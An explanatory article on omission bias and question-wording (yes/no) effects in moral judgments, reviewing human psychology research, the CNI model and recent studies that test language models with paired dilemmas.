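# Omission bias and question-wording effects in language models' moral judgments

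## How moral judgment is tested in people and in language models

Omission bias is the tendency to favour an option more when it results from not acting than when it requires an act. A question-wording effect is a change in judgment caused by asking about the same choice in different words. Psychologists have studied both in people for decades, and since 2023 researchers have looked for them in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Much of that work uses pairs of questions. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, a news article about a study of chatbots' moral decisions, includes one such pair. In both questions, you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. One question is whether you leave the meeting to help, and the other is whether you stay in the meeting rather than help.

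Answering "no" to the question about leaving means staying on the call, while answering "no" to the question about staying means going to help. Nobody can do both, so the two answers together contain no decision, and a friend who relied on either one would stay or go because of how they happened to word the question. Answering "yes" to both fails for the same reason. A consistent person who favors helping says "yes" to leaving and "no" to staying, and one who favors staying says the reverse.

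The test measures only whether answers are consistent with each other, regardless of whether they favor helping. A devoted roommate and a selfish one can therefore both pass. This is much of the test's appeal in ethics, where researchers seldom have a set of correct answers to compare against.

### Dilemmas and their options

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) defines a moral dilemma as a situation in which a person must put one value ahead of another to reach a solution. In a dilemma study, participants read a short story about such a situation and say what they would do, or what the person in the story should do. The best known are Trolley and Footbridge, which *A moral Turing test* takes from earlier research on people. In Trolley, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In Footbridge,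 the only way to save the group is to push a person onto the tracks.

Newer studies often use more realistic cases. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) includes dilemmas such as whether to allow a medically assisted suicide or blow the whistle on unethical practices (examples from Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). It also includes collective action problems, such as saving water during a drought, in which a person's own interest conflicts with the good of a group.

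Many moral dilemmas offer a choice between a cost-benefit option, which breaks a moral rule or sacrifices someone for a greater good, and a rule option, which keeps the rule and accepts a worse overall outcome. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, notes that these options correspond roughly to utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, and deontology, which judges them by duties and prohibitions.

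These labels describe courses of action, and a researcher cannot infer a respondent's motive from a single choice. Suppose that someone asked about Trolley, "Do you divert it?", answers "no". The respondent may be following the rule against killing, may be reluctant to act, or may have a habit of saying "no". Repeating the question would not help a researcher distinguish these explanations, because all three lead to the same answer.

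### Versions that should not differ

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman founded the heuristics-and-biases tradition, a branch of psychology that studies cognitive bias, in the 1970s. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) describes a cognitive bias as a systematic distortion. Researchers in this tradition usually test for one by writing two versions of a question that differ only in a feature that should not matter, and comparing the answers. If the judgment changes, that feature caused the change. When the feature is how the choice is described or how the question is phrased, the change is called a framing effect.

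To test for omission bias, a researcher must vary the default, meaning what happens in the story if the person deciding does nothing. The roommate pair does not do this, because doing nothing leaves you on the call whichever question you are asked. A preference for inaction would therefore produce "no" to leaving and "yes" to staying, which are consistent answers. Answering "no" to both must have another cause, probably the wording. Changing the default requires rewriting the story, as in a variant from 404 Media in which the meeting has not begun and the roommate is already beside you, asking for help. In that version, going to the meeting requires an act.

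*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a set of scenarios built on this principle. In one, you have hit a deer with your car, and it lies badly injured on the road. A friend who is with you knows how to kill it humanely. In the action frame, the friend will kill the deer only if you say so, while in the omission frame, the friend will kill it unless you step in.

| | Action frame | Omission frame |
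|---|---|---|
| Default | The deer goes on suffering | The deer dies quickly |
| Question | Will you have your friend euthanize the deer? | Will you stop your friend from euthanizing it? |
| "Yes" leads to | A quick death | Continued suffering |
| "No" leads to | Continued suffering | A quick death |

"Yes" in the action frame and "no" in the omission frame both favour the quick death, while the reverse answers favour letting the deer live. Lee and colleagues call either pair of answers frame-consistent. They count "no" twice as omission bias, because the respondent leaves things as they are both times even though the outcome of doing so has reversed, and "yes" twice as the opposite, action bias. But "no" means inaction in both deer frames, so a respondent who leaned towards saying "no" would look just like one who disliked acting. The roommate pair separates those two explanations.

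These tests assume that the versions are equivalent, which critics can contest. Huang, for instance, asks models in separate prompts whether they approve of a course of action and whether they oppose it. The two answers should be opposite, but a person who neither approves nor opposes would say "no" to both without contradiction, so Huang treats the opposite relation as a working assumption. Omission studies assume that doing harm and allowing it are morally equivalent, which is more controversial still because many people believe that doing harm is worse.

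### Putting the questions to a model

A researcher tests a language model by sending it a prompt, a text containing the story, the question and usually some instructions about the answer. For *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, researchers entered dilemmas from earlier human studies, in their original wording, into the ordinary chat windows of ChatGPT and Sonnet, one of Anthropic's Claude models. In larger studies, a program sends the prompts. Each request in Huang's study opened a new single-turn conversation, with no tools and no memory of earlier requests. When the two versions of a paired question are sent in separate conversations, the model can't adjust its second answer to match its first. A person who sees both versions may notice the similarity and make the answers consistent, which is why psychologists often give the versions to different people.

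The same prompt can still produce different answers. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is; *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* describes zero as the most deterministic value. In the usual formula, a word to which the model assigns the score z has a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. Changing the temperature can therefore make a model's answers more or less consistent even though its scores stay the same. For example, if a model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "no" 30% at a temperature of 1, the same scores yield "yes" about 84% of the time at 0.5 and about 60% at 2. Near zero, the answer is practically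 always "yes".

Temperature settings vary between studies. Oh and Demberg used 0.6. Huang used 1 throughout, partly because some providers accept no other value for models that reason before answering. People who use a chat window get the company's setting, which it may not disclose. A temperature of zero does not guarantee repeatable answers either. *On the variability of generative artificial intelligence methods in conceptual modeling* reports that outputs differed between runs of the same prompt, even at the minimum temperature. Companies also update their models, sometimes without notice. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, therefore wants researchers to publish the model version, the date, the temperature and the exact prompts.

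Studies also differ in the form of answer they require. Lee and colleagues told each model to reply with exactly "yes" or "no" and not to refuse, abstain or hedge. In their basic condition they also barred explanations because, they argued, writing out reasons would change what they were measuring. Forced answers are easy to count and compare with human choices, but they hide cases where a model would otherwise decline to choose. Oh and Demberg used dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed, and asked for one of two labels, "Case 1" or "Case 2". About a fifth of the replies in one run named neither and were excluded from the analysis. In some of these, the model said it could not choose because both cases involved people dying, which Oh and Demberg consider a good response in principle. When a model refused, *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* used a follow-up prompt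 asking it to pick one of the options.

Free-text answers avoid forcing the model to choose a set word. In one part of Huang's study, the model had to state in its own words the single course it would take, without using option letters or "yes" or "no". A second model then classified the reply as the cost-benefit option, the rule option or no clear commitment. This extra step needs checking because the classification can also be wrong. Huang also had models rate how acceptable each course was, on scales such as 0 to 10.

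Researchers must also decide what role to give the model. Cheung and colleagues asked models either to advise a person facing the dilemma or to emulate a person's decision. Asking for advice comes closest to what an ordinary user would receive. Asking models to emulate a person is relevant to some researchers' proposal to use models in place of human participants in psychology experiments. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) caution against that proposal in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. Lin (2025) argues in *From Prompts to Constructs* that the two uses need different evidence. Claims about how a model behaves require a measurement that holds up when the prompt changes in trivial ways, and claims that it simulates people also require a match with data from a particular human population.

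### Pretraining and chat fine-tuning

Companies train a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) point out in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that such a model tends to reproduce the most common patterns of word use in that text. The model can then continue a document, but it doesn't behave like an assistant until it goes through chat fine-tuning. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare answers and the training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer.

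A model might pick up a bias against acting during pretraining, because human writing contains human moral habits. Raters might also reward cautious replies during later training, teaching the model a caution that the original text did not contain. For some models, researchers can obtain both the pretrained and chat versions and give each the same dilemmas.

### Counting answers

Most results in this field are differences between two percentages, which researchers state in percentage points. Suppose a model favours helping the roommate in 45 of 100 runs when asked whether to leave, and in 70 of 100 when asked whether to stay. The gap is 25 percentage points. (The relative increase is 56%, which makes the same difference sound much larger.) Helping means answering "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, so a gap in this direction shows a lean towards "no". A respondent with no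 such lean would favour helping equally often under both wordings, whether 10% or 90% of the time.

Dilemmas also have to be difficult for a gap between wordings to show. If a model favours helping in 99 runs out of 100 under one wording, no other wording can raise the figure by more than one percentage point. Huang argues more generally that every bias will measure close to zero on questions that are easy for a model, however susceptible the model is.

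When a model is run 1,000 times with the same prompt and settings, every response is drawn from the same distribution, so the runs are not equivalent to a survey of 1,000 people. They are independent in that earlier trials don't affect later ones, which *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* counts as an advantage over human participants. But *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* compares the procedure to asking one participant the same question repeatedly. Statisticians use the term pseudoreplication for treating such repetitions as separate cases. FORRT, a project that promotes open and reproducible research, defines it as an artificial inflation of the sample.

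If a model answers "yes" in 800 of 1,000 runs, the margin of error on that 80% is about 2.5 percentage points. This shows fairly precisely how the model responds to that prompt at that temperature, but very little about other dilemmas or other models. If half of a human sample chooses to help, the sample may consist of people who always would and people who never would, whereas an even split across a model's runs comes from a single system and can change with the temperature. Huang made 1.35 million calls but calculated the margins of error by resampling the dilemmas, and the main comparisons use at most 18 of them.

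Comparisons between models and people must therefore measure how much each group's answers shift when the same dilemmas are given the same change of wording or default. Both may shift in the same direction but by different amounts, or a model may shift where people do not, or in the opposite direction from people. How well decades of research on people can help predict a model's answers to untested questions depends on which of the known effects are human biases of a different size and which occur only in models.

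## Omission bias in people, and whether it is an error

Jonathan Baron, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues did much of the early research on omission bias, and began publishing it around 1990. In *Reference points and omission bias*, Baron and Ritov (1994) describe three forms the bias can take. People may judge a bad outcome less harshly when someone lets it happen than when someone brings it about. They may choose an omission that does more harm over an act that does less, which Baron and Ritov call a reversal. And when each of two options is better in a different respect, they may prefer the one that requires no act. Reversals are the most worrying because the person accepts a worse result to avoid acting.

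### Telling it apart from similar effects

Omission bias is easy to confuse with status quo bias, a preference for the present state of affairs, because doing nothing usually leaves things as they are. The two biases favor different choices when inaction brings about a change. Suppose your employer will move you to a new pension plan unless you sign a form to keep the old one. Status quo bias would lead you to sign the form, while omission bias would lead you to do nothing and end up in the new plan.

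Ritov and Baron ran experiments with this structure in 1992 and found that participants favoured giving up the status quo. Participants had no preference for the status quo when both options required an act, but they still preferred the option that required no act when both led to something new. Most of what earlier researchers had called status quo bias therefore looked like omission bias. Schweitzer later found some status quo bias even where neither option was an omission, which suggests that both effects exist.

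Lee and colleagues' deer scenario also has this structure. In its omission frame, the deer is alive now and will die unless you stop a friend. Someone who only wanted to preserve the status quo would stop the friend in that frame and decline to order the killing in the action frame. Those answers are frame-consistent, so status quo bias can't explain why a respondent favours inaction both times.

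Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, may cause omission bias. If people compare outcomes with the result of doing nothing, they see the risk a vaccine adds as a loss and the disease risk it removes as a gain, so the vaccine risk counts for more. In support, Baron and Ritov cite a finding that omission bias fell sharply when participants learned that the children the vaccine would kill were the same ones who would have died of the disease. But some people refuse to accept any vaccine risk, and loss aversion can explain that only if they give the gain no weight.

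Baron and Ritov also asked 62 students to compare the feelings of two investors who had each made 6,000 shekels but would have made 4,000 more with the other choice. One had kept the same shares and the other had switched. Forty-two students thought the investor who had done nothing would feel better, and the number was the same when both investors had lost money. When the investors had got the better of the two possible results, a small majority thought the one who had switched would feel better. The students' answers depended on whether the alternative would have been better, not on whether the investors had lost money.

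A moral rule against harming also differs from omission bias. "First, do no harm" forbids harmful acts, so in Footbridge it favors doing nothing, as omission bias does. But the rule doesn't apply to choices about pension plans or shares, or to any other act that harms nobody.

### Vaccines and salad dressing

In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (2012, first published in 1990), Ritov and Baron asked participants to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill some children. Participants stated the highest death rate from the vaccine that they would accept. Anyone who only wanted the child to survive should have accepted any rate below 10 in 10,000, but most answers were well below 9, and the average among these reluctant participants was about 5. A parent with a limit of 5 would refuse a vaccine that kills 6 children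 in 10,000, leaving the child with the larger risk from flu.

Participants were also reluctant to vaccinate when they imagined themselves as policy makers deciding for many children. Some explained that they would be responsible for deaths from the vaccine but less responsible, or not at all, for deaths from the disease. Participants were more reluctant when the vaccine endangered only a particular risk group, even though the overall risk was the same and no test was available to show who was in the group.

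Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, used stories about people who meant to do harm. In one, John, an amateur tennis player, is about to face Ivan Lendl in a final and knows that Lendl is allergic to an ingredient in the club's salad dressing. John either recommends the dressing or says nothing while Lendl orders it. In another, a witness to a car accident hopes that the innocent driver will take the blame, and either lies to the police or stays silent.

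Fifty-seven students read all the endings side by side and rated how immoral each one was. For the tennis story, 37 of them (65%) rated every omission as less bad than the corresponding acts, and only one rated an omission as worse. For the accident story, 39 (68%) rated the omissions as less bad, and nobody rated one as worse. Among students who made a distinction, the average gap was about 28 points on a 100-point scale, with individual gaps from 1 to 70. Careless reading is unlikely to explain these ratings, because the students could see what differed between the endings and had to justify their ratings in writing. Most of those who showed the bias in the tennis story said that John had done more to cause the outcome when he spoke.

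Some students might still have suspected that John meant less harm when he stayed silent. Spranca and colleagues therefore wrote a version in which John is about to recommend the dressing when Lendl orders it unprompted. Of 35 participants who considered the intentions equal in at least one of the two stories, 12 (34%) judged the act more immoral, and none judged the omission more immoral. This is strong evidence that the bias can persist when people consider the intentions equal, but it appeared in only about half as many people as before. The new version also left out what happened afterwards and asked the question differently, so the drop may not be due to intention alone.

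In a third experiment, a railway mechanic could switch a runaway train between a track with two men on it and a track with three. Of 32 participants with usable answers, 21 thought it worse to steer the train towards the three men than to let it roll towards them. When the train went towards the two men instead, which was the better outcome, 10 participants ranked steering it there higher and 9 ranked letting it roll there higher. If participants had merely assumed that acts are more deliberate than omissions, they should have praised the helpful act about as readily as they condemned the harmful one.

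A fourth experiment made the participant the decision maker, so that other people's intentions played no part. Doing nothing carried a 20% risk of brain damage and treatment a 15% risk, or the other way round. On a scale from −100 to 100, the 48 participants rated inaction 16 points higher than treatment on average. But they rated the riskier inaction above the safer treatment in only 19 of 144 comparisons (13%), and the riskier treatment above the safer inaction in 3 of 144 (2%). So most people rate an act somewhat lower, but this doesn't change which option they rank first.

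### How large the effect is

Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the tennis and accident experiment with 313 Americans and registered their plan in advance. Each participant saw only one ending of each story. Those who read about an act still rated it as more immoral than others rated the omission. Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of answers, was 0.45 for the tennis story and 0.47 for the accident. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the act would be harsher than a randomly chosen rating of the omission about 62% of the time. Participants also awarded the victim more compensation after an act, with a d of 0.53 for the tennis story and 0.40 for the accident.

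A weakness of this design is that participants thought the person who acted had intended the harm more, by 0.28 in the tennis story and 0.58 in the accident. They also agreed more strongly that this person had understood what effect the behaviour would have. Jamison and colleagues treat that last question as a measure of causation, but its wording concerns knowledge at least as much. Some participants may therefore have blamed John less for staying silent because they thought he had less intent or knowledge, which would be a reasonable inference rather than a bias.

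Yeung, Yay and Feldman pooled 49 effects from 21 samples in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a preregistered meta-analysis. The overall effect was 0.45 on nearly the same scale (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77), so the true average could be anywhere from slight to large. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. A language model that answers "Will you stop your friend?" is making a decision, so the human figures for blame would be the wrong comparison.

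Some tests suggested that journals had published positive results more readily than negative ones, though omission bias remained after most corrections for this. The size of omission bias may depend on whether the person has a role that carries responsibility, whether people judge themselves or others, the kind of outcome at stake, and the study's design. These four findings are tentative because there were so few samples.

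The gap between how wrong people judge acts and omissions also depends on the kind of offence. DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban (2012), in *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, asked people to rate the wrongness of various offences as acts and as omissions. Injury averaged 20.0 as an act and 11.8 as an omission. The gap was smaller for euthanasia (17.5 against 12.6) and not statistically significant for marijuana.

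The vaccination results are the most disputed. In *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, Connolly and Reb (2003) asked 103 undergraduates and 192 other adults whether they would vaccinate when the risks of disease and vaccination were balanced, and a clear majority of both groups chose to vaccinate. Two further experiments identified problems with the earlier measures that could have made a majority look opposed to vaccination. Critics particularly doubted the practice of asking people for a tolerable death rate, which is harder than choosing whether to vaccinate. Connolly and Reb argue that people's choices depend on how much regret they expect to feel if things go badly, which led some participants towards the vaccine and others away from it. Few participants mentioned action or inaction in their reasons.

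Baron and Ritov replied in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality* (2004), reporting new data that showed the bias with methods they considered appropriate. They also found that some people favour action, and that much of the bias reflects a distinction between direct and indirect causation rather than between action and inaction. They argue that the bias is worth worrying about even if only a substantial minority has it. There is also some evidence from real decisions. For *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues sent 200 surveys to subscribers of a magazine that had run articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine, and found that the bias correlated with mothers' resistance to vaccination. Readers of such a magazine are hardly typical parents, though, and a correlation can't establish that the bias caused the resistance.

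Connolly and Reb's criticism does not undermine the tennis and accident results, which are the ones that replicated. The safest conclusion is that people, on average, blame harmful acts moderately more than harmful omissions, while the evidence that they will accept a worse outcome to avoid acting is weaker and concerns fewer people.

### Why psychologists call it an error, and who disagrees

Apply the case for calling it a bias to the two endings of the tennis story in which Lendl falls ill:

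1. The outcome is equally bad in both endings.
2. John intends that outcome equally in both.
3. John knows equally well, in both, what will happen.
4. Nothing else about how the outcome came about affects how much blame John deserves.

So John deserves equal blame in both cases, and anyone who blames him more in one has made a mistake. Spranca and colleagues add that this holds only if the difference in effort is trivial and neither choice sets a precedent that the other would not.

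An experimenter can write a story in which an act and an omission have the same outcome, intention and knowledge behind them, but in everyday life these often differ. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* points out that staying passive usually takes less time and thought, and that passive people may not even realise they have a choice. A general habit of blaming omissions less is therefore sensible, and Spranca and colleagues think the error is applying it to cases where the usual reasons for it are missing. They compare this to a student who learns the formula for the area of a parallelogram and then uses it on a trapezoid.

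A philosopher who defends the distinction between doing and allowing harm can accept everything the story stipulates and still hold that something else matters. Baron and Goodwin, who criticize the distinction, describe it in *Consequences, norms, and inaction* (2020) as the principle that causing someone's death is impermissible while allowing the same death may be permissible. One common reason for holding it is that a killer takes away a life the victim would otherwise have kept, whereas someone who fails to help leaves the victim no worse off than if nobody had been there. Many participants in the later experiments by Spranca and colleagues reasoned this way, treating it as relevant that the harm would have happened even if the person who allowed it had not been there.

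Only a few things John could say would make Lendl ill, but there are countless ways for him not to warn Lendl. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, whose work Spranca and colleagues rely on, finds no moral significance in this difference and asks why the number of available movements should affect how bad the behaviour is. On this view, what matters is whether John had another option that would have led to a different outcome, and he had one in both endings.

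Defenders of the distinction between acts and omissions mostly appeal to intuitions about particular cases, such as that it is wrong to shoot one prisoner to stop a dictator from shooting ten. Spranca and colleagues reply that other features can explain such intuitions (giving in to the dictator would encourage more threats) and that philosophers can be biased too. They also suspect that the distinction appeals to self-interest, since people who are responsible only for what they do need not worry about those they fail to help. Defenders can reply that if we were as responsible for every harm we could prevent as for every harm we cause, we would have very little of our lives left to ourselves.

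Baron (1994), in *Nonconsequentialist decisions*, tries to avoid pitting intuitions against each other by asking which norm we have reason to want others to follow. If a girl has a 10 in 10,000 risk of dying from a disease and a 5 in 10,000 risk of dying from the vaccine, it is in her interest that whoever decides for her ignores the difference between acts and omissions. When Baron gave participants this kind of argument in an earlier experiment, it largely eliminated their bias.

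Baron's argument counts heavily against people who refuse a vaccine that is safer than the disease, because the same child faces both risks. It counts much less against people who refuse to push someone off a footbridge, because that person would die for the benefit of others. Similarly, a patient whose organs could save five people has a strong interest in a norm against killing patients.

The dispute also affects what "bias" means. Spranca and colleagues apply the word to any way of thinking that keeps us from achieving our goals, including altruistic ones, so people can have the bias and still stand by their judgment after careful thought. When a change of wording changes people's decisions, however, their choices contradict each other whatever moral theory they hold. As Baron notes, they would easily recognise that the two descriptions fit the same situation.

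### Favouring inaction in both versions

Respondents who favour inaction in both versions of a scenario are harder to defend. In the action frame of the deer scenario, someone who lets the animal go on suffering can appeal to a rule against killing. But that rule gives the same person no reason to stand by in the omission frame, where the friend kills the deer and stepping in would not kill anything. Defending both choices requires a further claim, for example that stopping the friend also does harm because it prolongs the suffering.

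That claim can justify doing nothing in both frames, but only within limits. Let D be how bad the death is and S how bad the continued suffering is, and suppose that a harm counts k times as much when you do it as when you allow it, where k is greater than 1. You will then do nothing in the action frame if kD is greater than S, and nothing in the omission frame if kS is greater than D. Both conditions hold only if neither harm is k or more times as bad as the other. If k is 2 and the suffering is 1.5 times as bad as the death, you can do nothing in both frames without contradicting yourself, but if the suffering is three times as bad, you should order the killing in the action frame.

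So the distinction between doing and allowing can excuse double inaction when the outcomes are fairly close, but k must keep growing as they move apart. Even in the close cases, whether the deer lives or dies awkwardly depends entirely on what the friend was already going to do. A defender could claim only that doing nothing is permissible in both frames. That would clear the respondent of wrongdoing, but it wouldn't explain why people should favour inaction when acting is also permissible.

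### Separating norms from inaction with the CNI model

*Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* notes that the cost-benefit option in the usual sacrificial dilemmas always requires an act. In 2017, Bertram Gawronski and colleagues introduced the CNI model (consequences, norms and inaction) to separate moral norms from a reluctance to act. Researchers have since also applied it to language models.

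The model treats each answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability C, the respondent chooses the option with the better consequences. Otherwise, the respondent follows the moral norm with probability N. If neither the consequences nor the norm determines the answer, the respondent does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I. An I of 0.5 means no general preference between acting and doing nothing, and a higher value means a preference for doing nothing.

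Estimating these probabilities requires four kinds of item. In one story used by Gawronski and colleagues, a surgeon could kill a patient and use the organs to save others. This is a standard dilemma, because the norm forbids the killing but the consequences favour it. In the reversed dilemma, another surgeon is about to kill the patient for the same purpose and you could intervene, so the norm favours acting and the consequences favour doing nothing. In the other two kinds of item, the norm and the consequences both favour acting or both favour doing nothing. The last column of the table shows a worked example in which C is 0.3, N is 0.5 and I is 0.6.

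| Item | Norm favours | Consequences favour | Probability of acting | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dilemma | Inaction | Action | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 44% |
| Reversed dilemma | Action | Inaction | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 49% |
| Agreement against acting | Inaction | Inaction | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 14% |
| Agreement for acting | Action | Action | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 79% |

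A researcher could calculate C and N from the percentages alone. People act in 44% of standard dilemmas and in 14% of cases where the norm and the consequences both oppose acting, and the 30-point difference is C. They act in 49% of reversed dilemmas, which is 35 points above the same 14%. Dividing 0.35 by 1 − C, or 0.7, gives an N of 0.5.

The value of I comes from what Baron and Goodwin call "perverse" answers, which go against both the norm and the consequences. In the example, 14% of people act when both oppose acting, and 21% do nothing when both favour it. Inaction makes up 21 of those 35 percentage points, so I is 0.6.

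Baron and Goodwin (2021), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, a second paper with the same main title, object that the estimate of I depends too heavily on perverse answers. They describe a health provider choosing between a screening test for all its members, which would save 1,000 lives, and a test for a random half of them, which would save 1,100. Testing everyone is fairer but saves fewer lives. If it also saved more lives, hardly anyone would have a reason to reject it, so there would be almost no perverse answers from which to estimate I. Researchers get enough of these answers only when their items are ambiguous, and participants may then be responding to norms or consequences that the researchers did not have in mind.

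Reversing a dilemma can also change the strength of the norm. Baron and Goodwin argue that the norm against killing a patient is much stronger than any norm requiring you to stop another surgeon from doing so, but the CNI model uses a single N for both. Suppose people have no general preference for action or inaction, so that I is really 0.5, and C is 0.3. Suppose also that they follow the norm against killing with probability 0.7 and the norm to intervene with probability 0.3. They would then act in 40.5% of standard dilemmas, 45.5% of reversed ones, 10.5% of cases where both the norm and the consequences oppose acting, and 75.5% of cases where both favour it. The model fits these four figures perfectly with an N of 0.5 and an I of 0.7. That estimate of I would indicate a clear preference for inaction in people who have none.

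A general reluctance to act should also show up across all four kinds of item. Baron and Goodwin treated the four kinds as a four-question test of how readily people act, using data from Gawronski and colleagues, and found that its reliability was essentially zero. Answers to the two kinds of item in which the norm and the consequences agree were negatively correlated. Baron and Goodwin acknowledge that this doesn't make the method useless, because opposing influences might cancel out, but the results suggest that other influences are much stronger than any general tendency to act or not.

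Gawronski and colleagues replied in 2020 with further data showing that the model fits well across scenarios as well as across people. They also defended their items, saying that most participants classify the norms and consequences as intended. Baron and Goodwin accept that the model fits, and that this answers much of their complaint about inconsistency between scenarios. But they argue that a good fit doesn't guarantee correct estimates, and the surgeon calculation supports this. They also argue that majority agreement isn't enough, since a minority who read an item differently could give most of the perverse answers.

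The two sides moved closer on whether a preference for inaction belongs in a separate category. Gawronski and colleagues had distinguished a general bias against action from the principle of doing and allowing, which applies only to harmful action. Baron and Goodwin first answered that any preference for inaction is deontological, because it concerns something other than consequences. A year later they conceded that there was room for another interpretation, partly because people also favour harmful omissions when only their own interests are at stake.

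Baron and Goodwin recommend measuring a lean towards inaction with many cases in which the consequences are identical and no norm favours either side, such as a vaccine exactly as dangerous as the disease. Another approach is to change only the default, keeping the norm and the consequences fixed. In an experiment based on the screening example, they varied which test was already in place, so that choosing the fair option only sometimes required a switch. Perverse answers largely disappeared. Using only the dilemmas in which fairness and lives saved conflict, they could separately estimate how people weigh the norm against consequences and how far they lean towards action or inaction. The estimates for individual participants in one story correlated with those in another.

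## The experiments that found a stronger omission bias and a bias towards "no" in models

Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, researchers at University College London and the University of California, Los Angeles, published their comparison of people and language models in June 2025. Huang later reused their dilemmas, and Lee and colleagues adopted their definition of omission bias in a model. Three of the paper's four studies compare models with human participants. The fourth compares versions of one model to test whether chat fine-tuning causes the biases.

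### Choosing to do nothing

In Study 1, Cheung and colleagues gave 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to four models: OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1-Instruct. Nine of the dilemmas were collective action problems. The other 13 offered a choice between a cost-benefit option and a rule option. According to Huang, these stories come from a collection that Körner and Deutsch built from historical events. Huang gives them short names such as "Lifeboat", "Tyrannicide" and "Ransom".

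In the 13 moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and they did so more often than the participants. Dolan reports that the models preferred inaction whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule. Respect for rules can't explain that pattern, though it could have explained a general tendency towards inaction, because breaking a rule usually takes an act and keeping it usually doesn't.

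This comparison uses at most 13 stories, which is few for a claim about moral dilemmas in general, however many times each model answers them. Lee and colleagues describe 13 pairs, each with an action frame and an omission frame. Huang's list, taken from the materials Cheung and colleagues released, has an omission version for only six of the 13, including the stories about a ransom, a medicine and an assisted suicide, though Huang may have left some out.

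Dolan also gives an example in which the models were more likely than people to recommend leaving things as they were when asked whether to legalise a controversial practice that would benefit public health. This fits omission bias and status quo bias equally well, since not legalising the practice is both doing nothing and keeping the present law.

In the collective action problems, the models chose the altruistic option, such as donating money or helping a competitor, more often than participants did. According to Dolan, Cheung and colleagues caution that this may reflect training to be helpful and avoid harm rather than deep moral reasoning.

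### Turning the question round

For the preregistered Study 2, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions and recruited 474 new participants. The omission bias appeared again. Most of the models also leaned towards "no", so their decision or advice depended on how the question was worded.

In these pairs, Huang explains, the story stays the same, but "yes" to one question picks the cost-benefit option and "yes" to the other picks the rule option. For one dilemma, about an endowment, the questions ask whether you approve of a course of action and whether you oppose it. In the others, the second question names the opposite course, as in "Do you leave?" and "Do you stay?". As with the roommate pair, a reluctance to act can't make the answers contradict each other. The cause of the contradictions is a separate question, because reversing a question changes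 several things at once.

People's decisions also shifted slightly with the wording, though much less than the models' did. Cheung and colleagues therefore call the yes–no bias new and the omission bias a stronger form of a bias people also have.

An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, contains only the first two studies. Its abstract reports that models other than GPT-4o tended to answer "no", whereas the published abstract refers to "most LLMs" and names no exception. The earlier version also gives 490 participants for Study 2, not 474, and lists the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, so the two abstracts may not describe exactly the same data. Study 3, which used different dilemmas, is therefore also relevant to whether GPT-4o has a yes–no bias.

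### Separating the two biases with four questions

A researcher can measure both biases at once by independently varying whether an option requires an act and whether choosing it means answering "yes" or "no". This gives four questions instead of two. The table applies the method to the injured deer, using invented percentages for how often a model chooses the quick death.

| | The death requires an act | The death follows from inaction |
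|---|---|---|
| "Yes" chooses it | "Will you have your friend kill the deer?" 30% | "Will you let your friend go ahead?" 60% |
| "No" chooses it | "Will you leave the deer as it is?" 50% | "Will you stop your friend?" 80% |

Within either row, the quick death is 30 points more popular when it follows from inaction, which is the omission effect. Within either column, it is 20 points more popular when choosing it means answering "no", which is the effect of the answer word.

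If a researcher asks only the two questions that Lee and colleagues use, "Will you have your friend kill the deer?" and "Will you stop your friend?", the results are 30% and 80%. The 50-point gap is the sum of the two effects, but these two figures don't show how large each effect is. A researcher who asked only the other two questions would get 50% and 60%, a gap of 10 points, because the lean towards "no" works against the preference for inaction. If the word effect were 40 points and the omission effect still 30, this second comparison would even suggest a preference for acting.

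Someone with all four answers can calculate both effects from these two gaps. The omission effect is half their sum, (50 + 10) / 2 = 30, and the word effect is half their difference, (50 − 10) / 2 = 20.

The invented effects add up exactly, but real ones often don't. If the model nearly always chose the quick death when it followed from inaction, whichever word it was paired with, the word effect could be large in one column and tiny in the other. An average would then describe neither column, which is a reason to report all four percentages.

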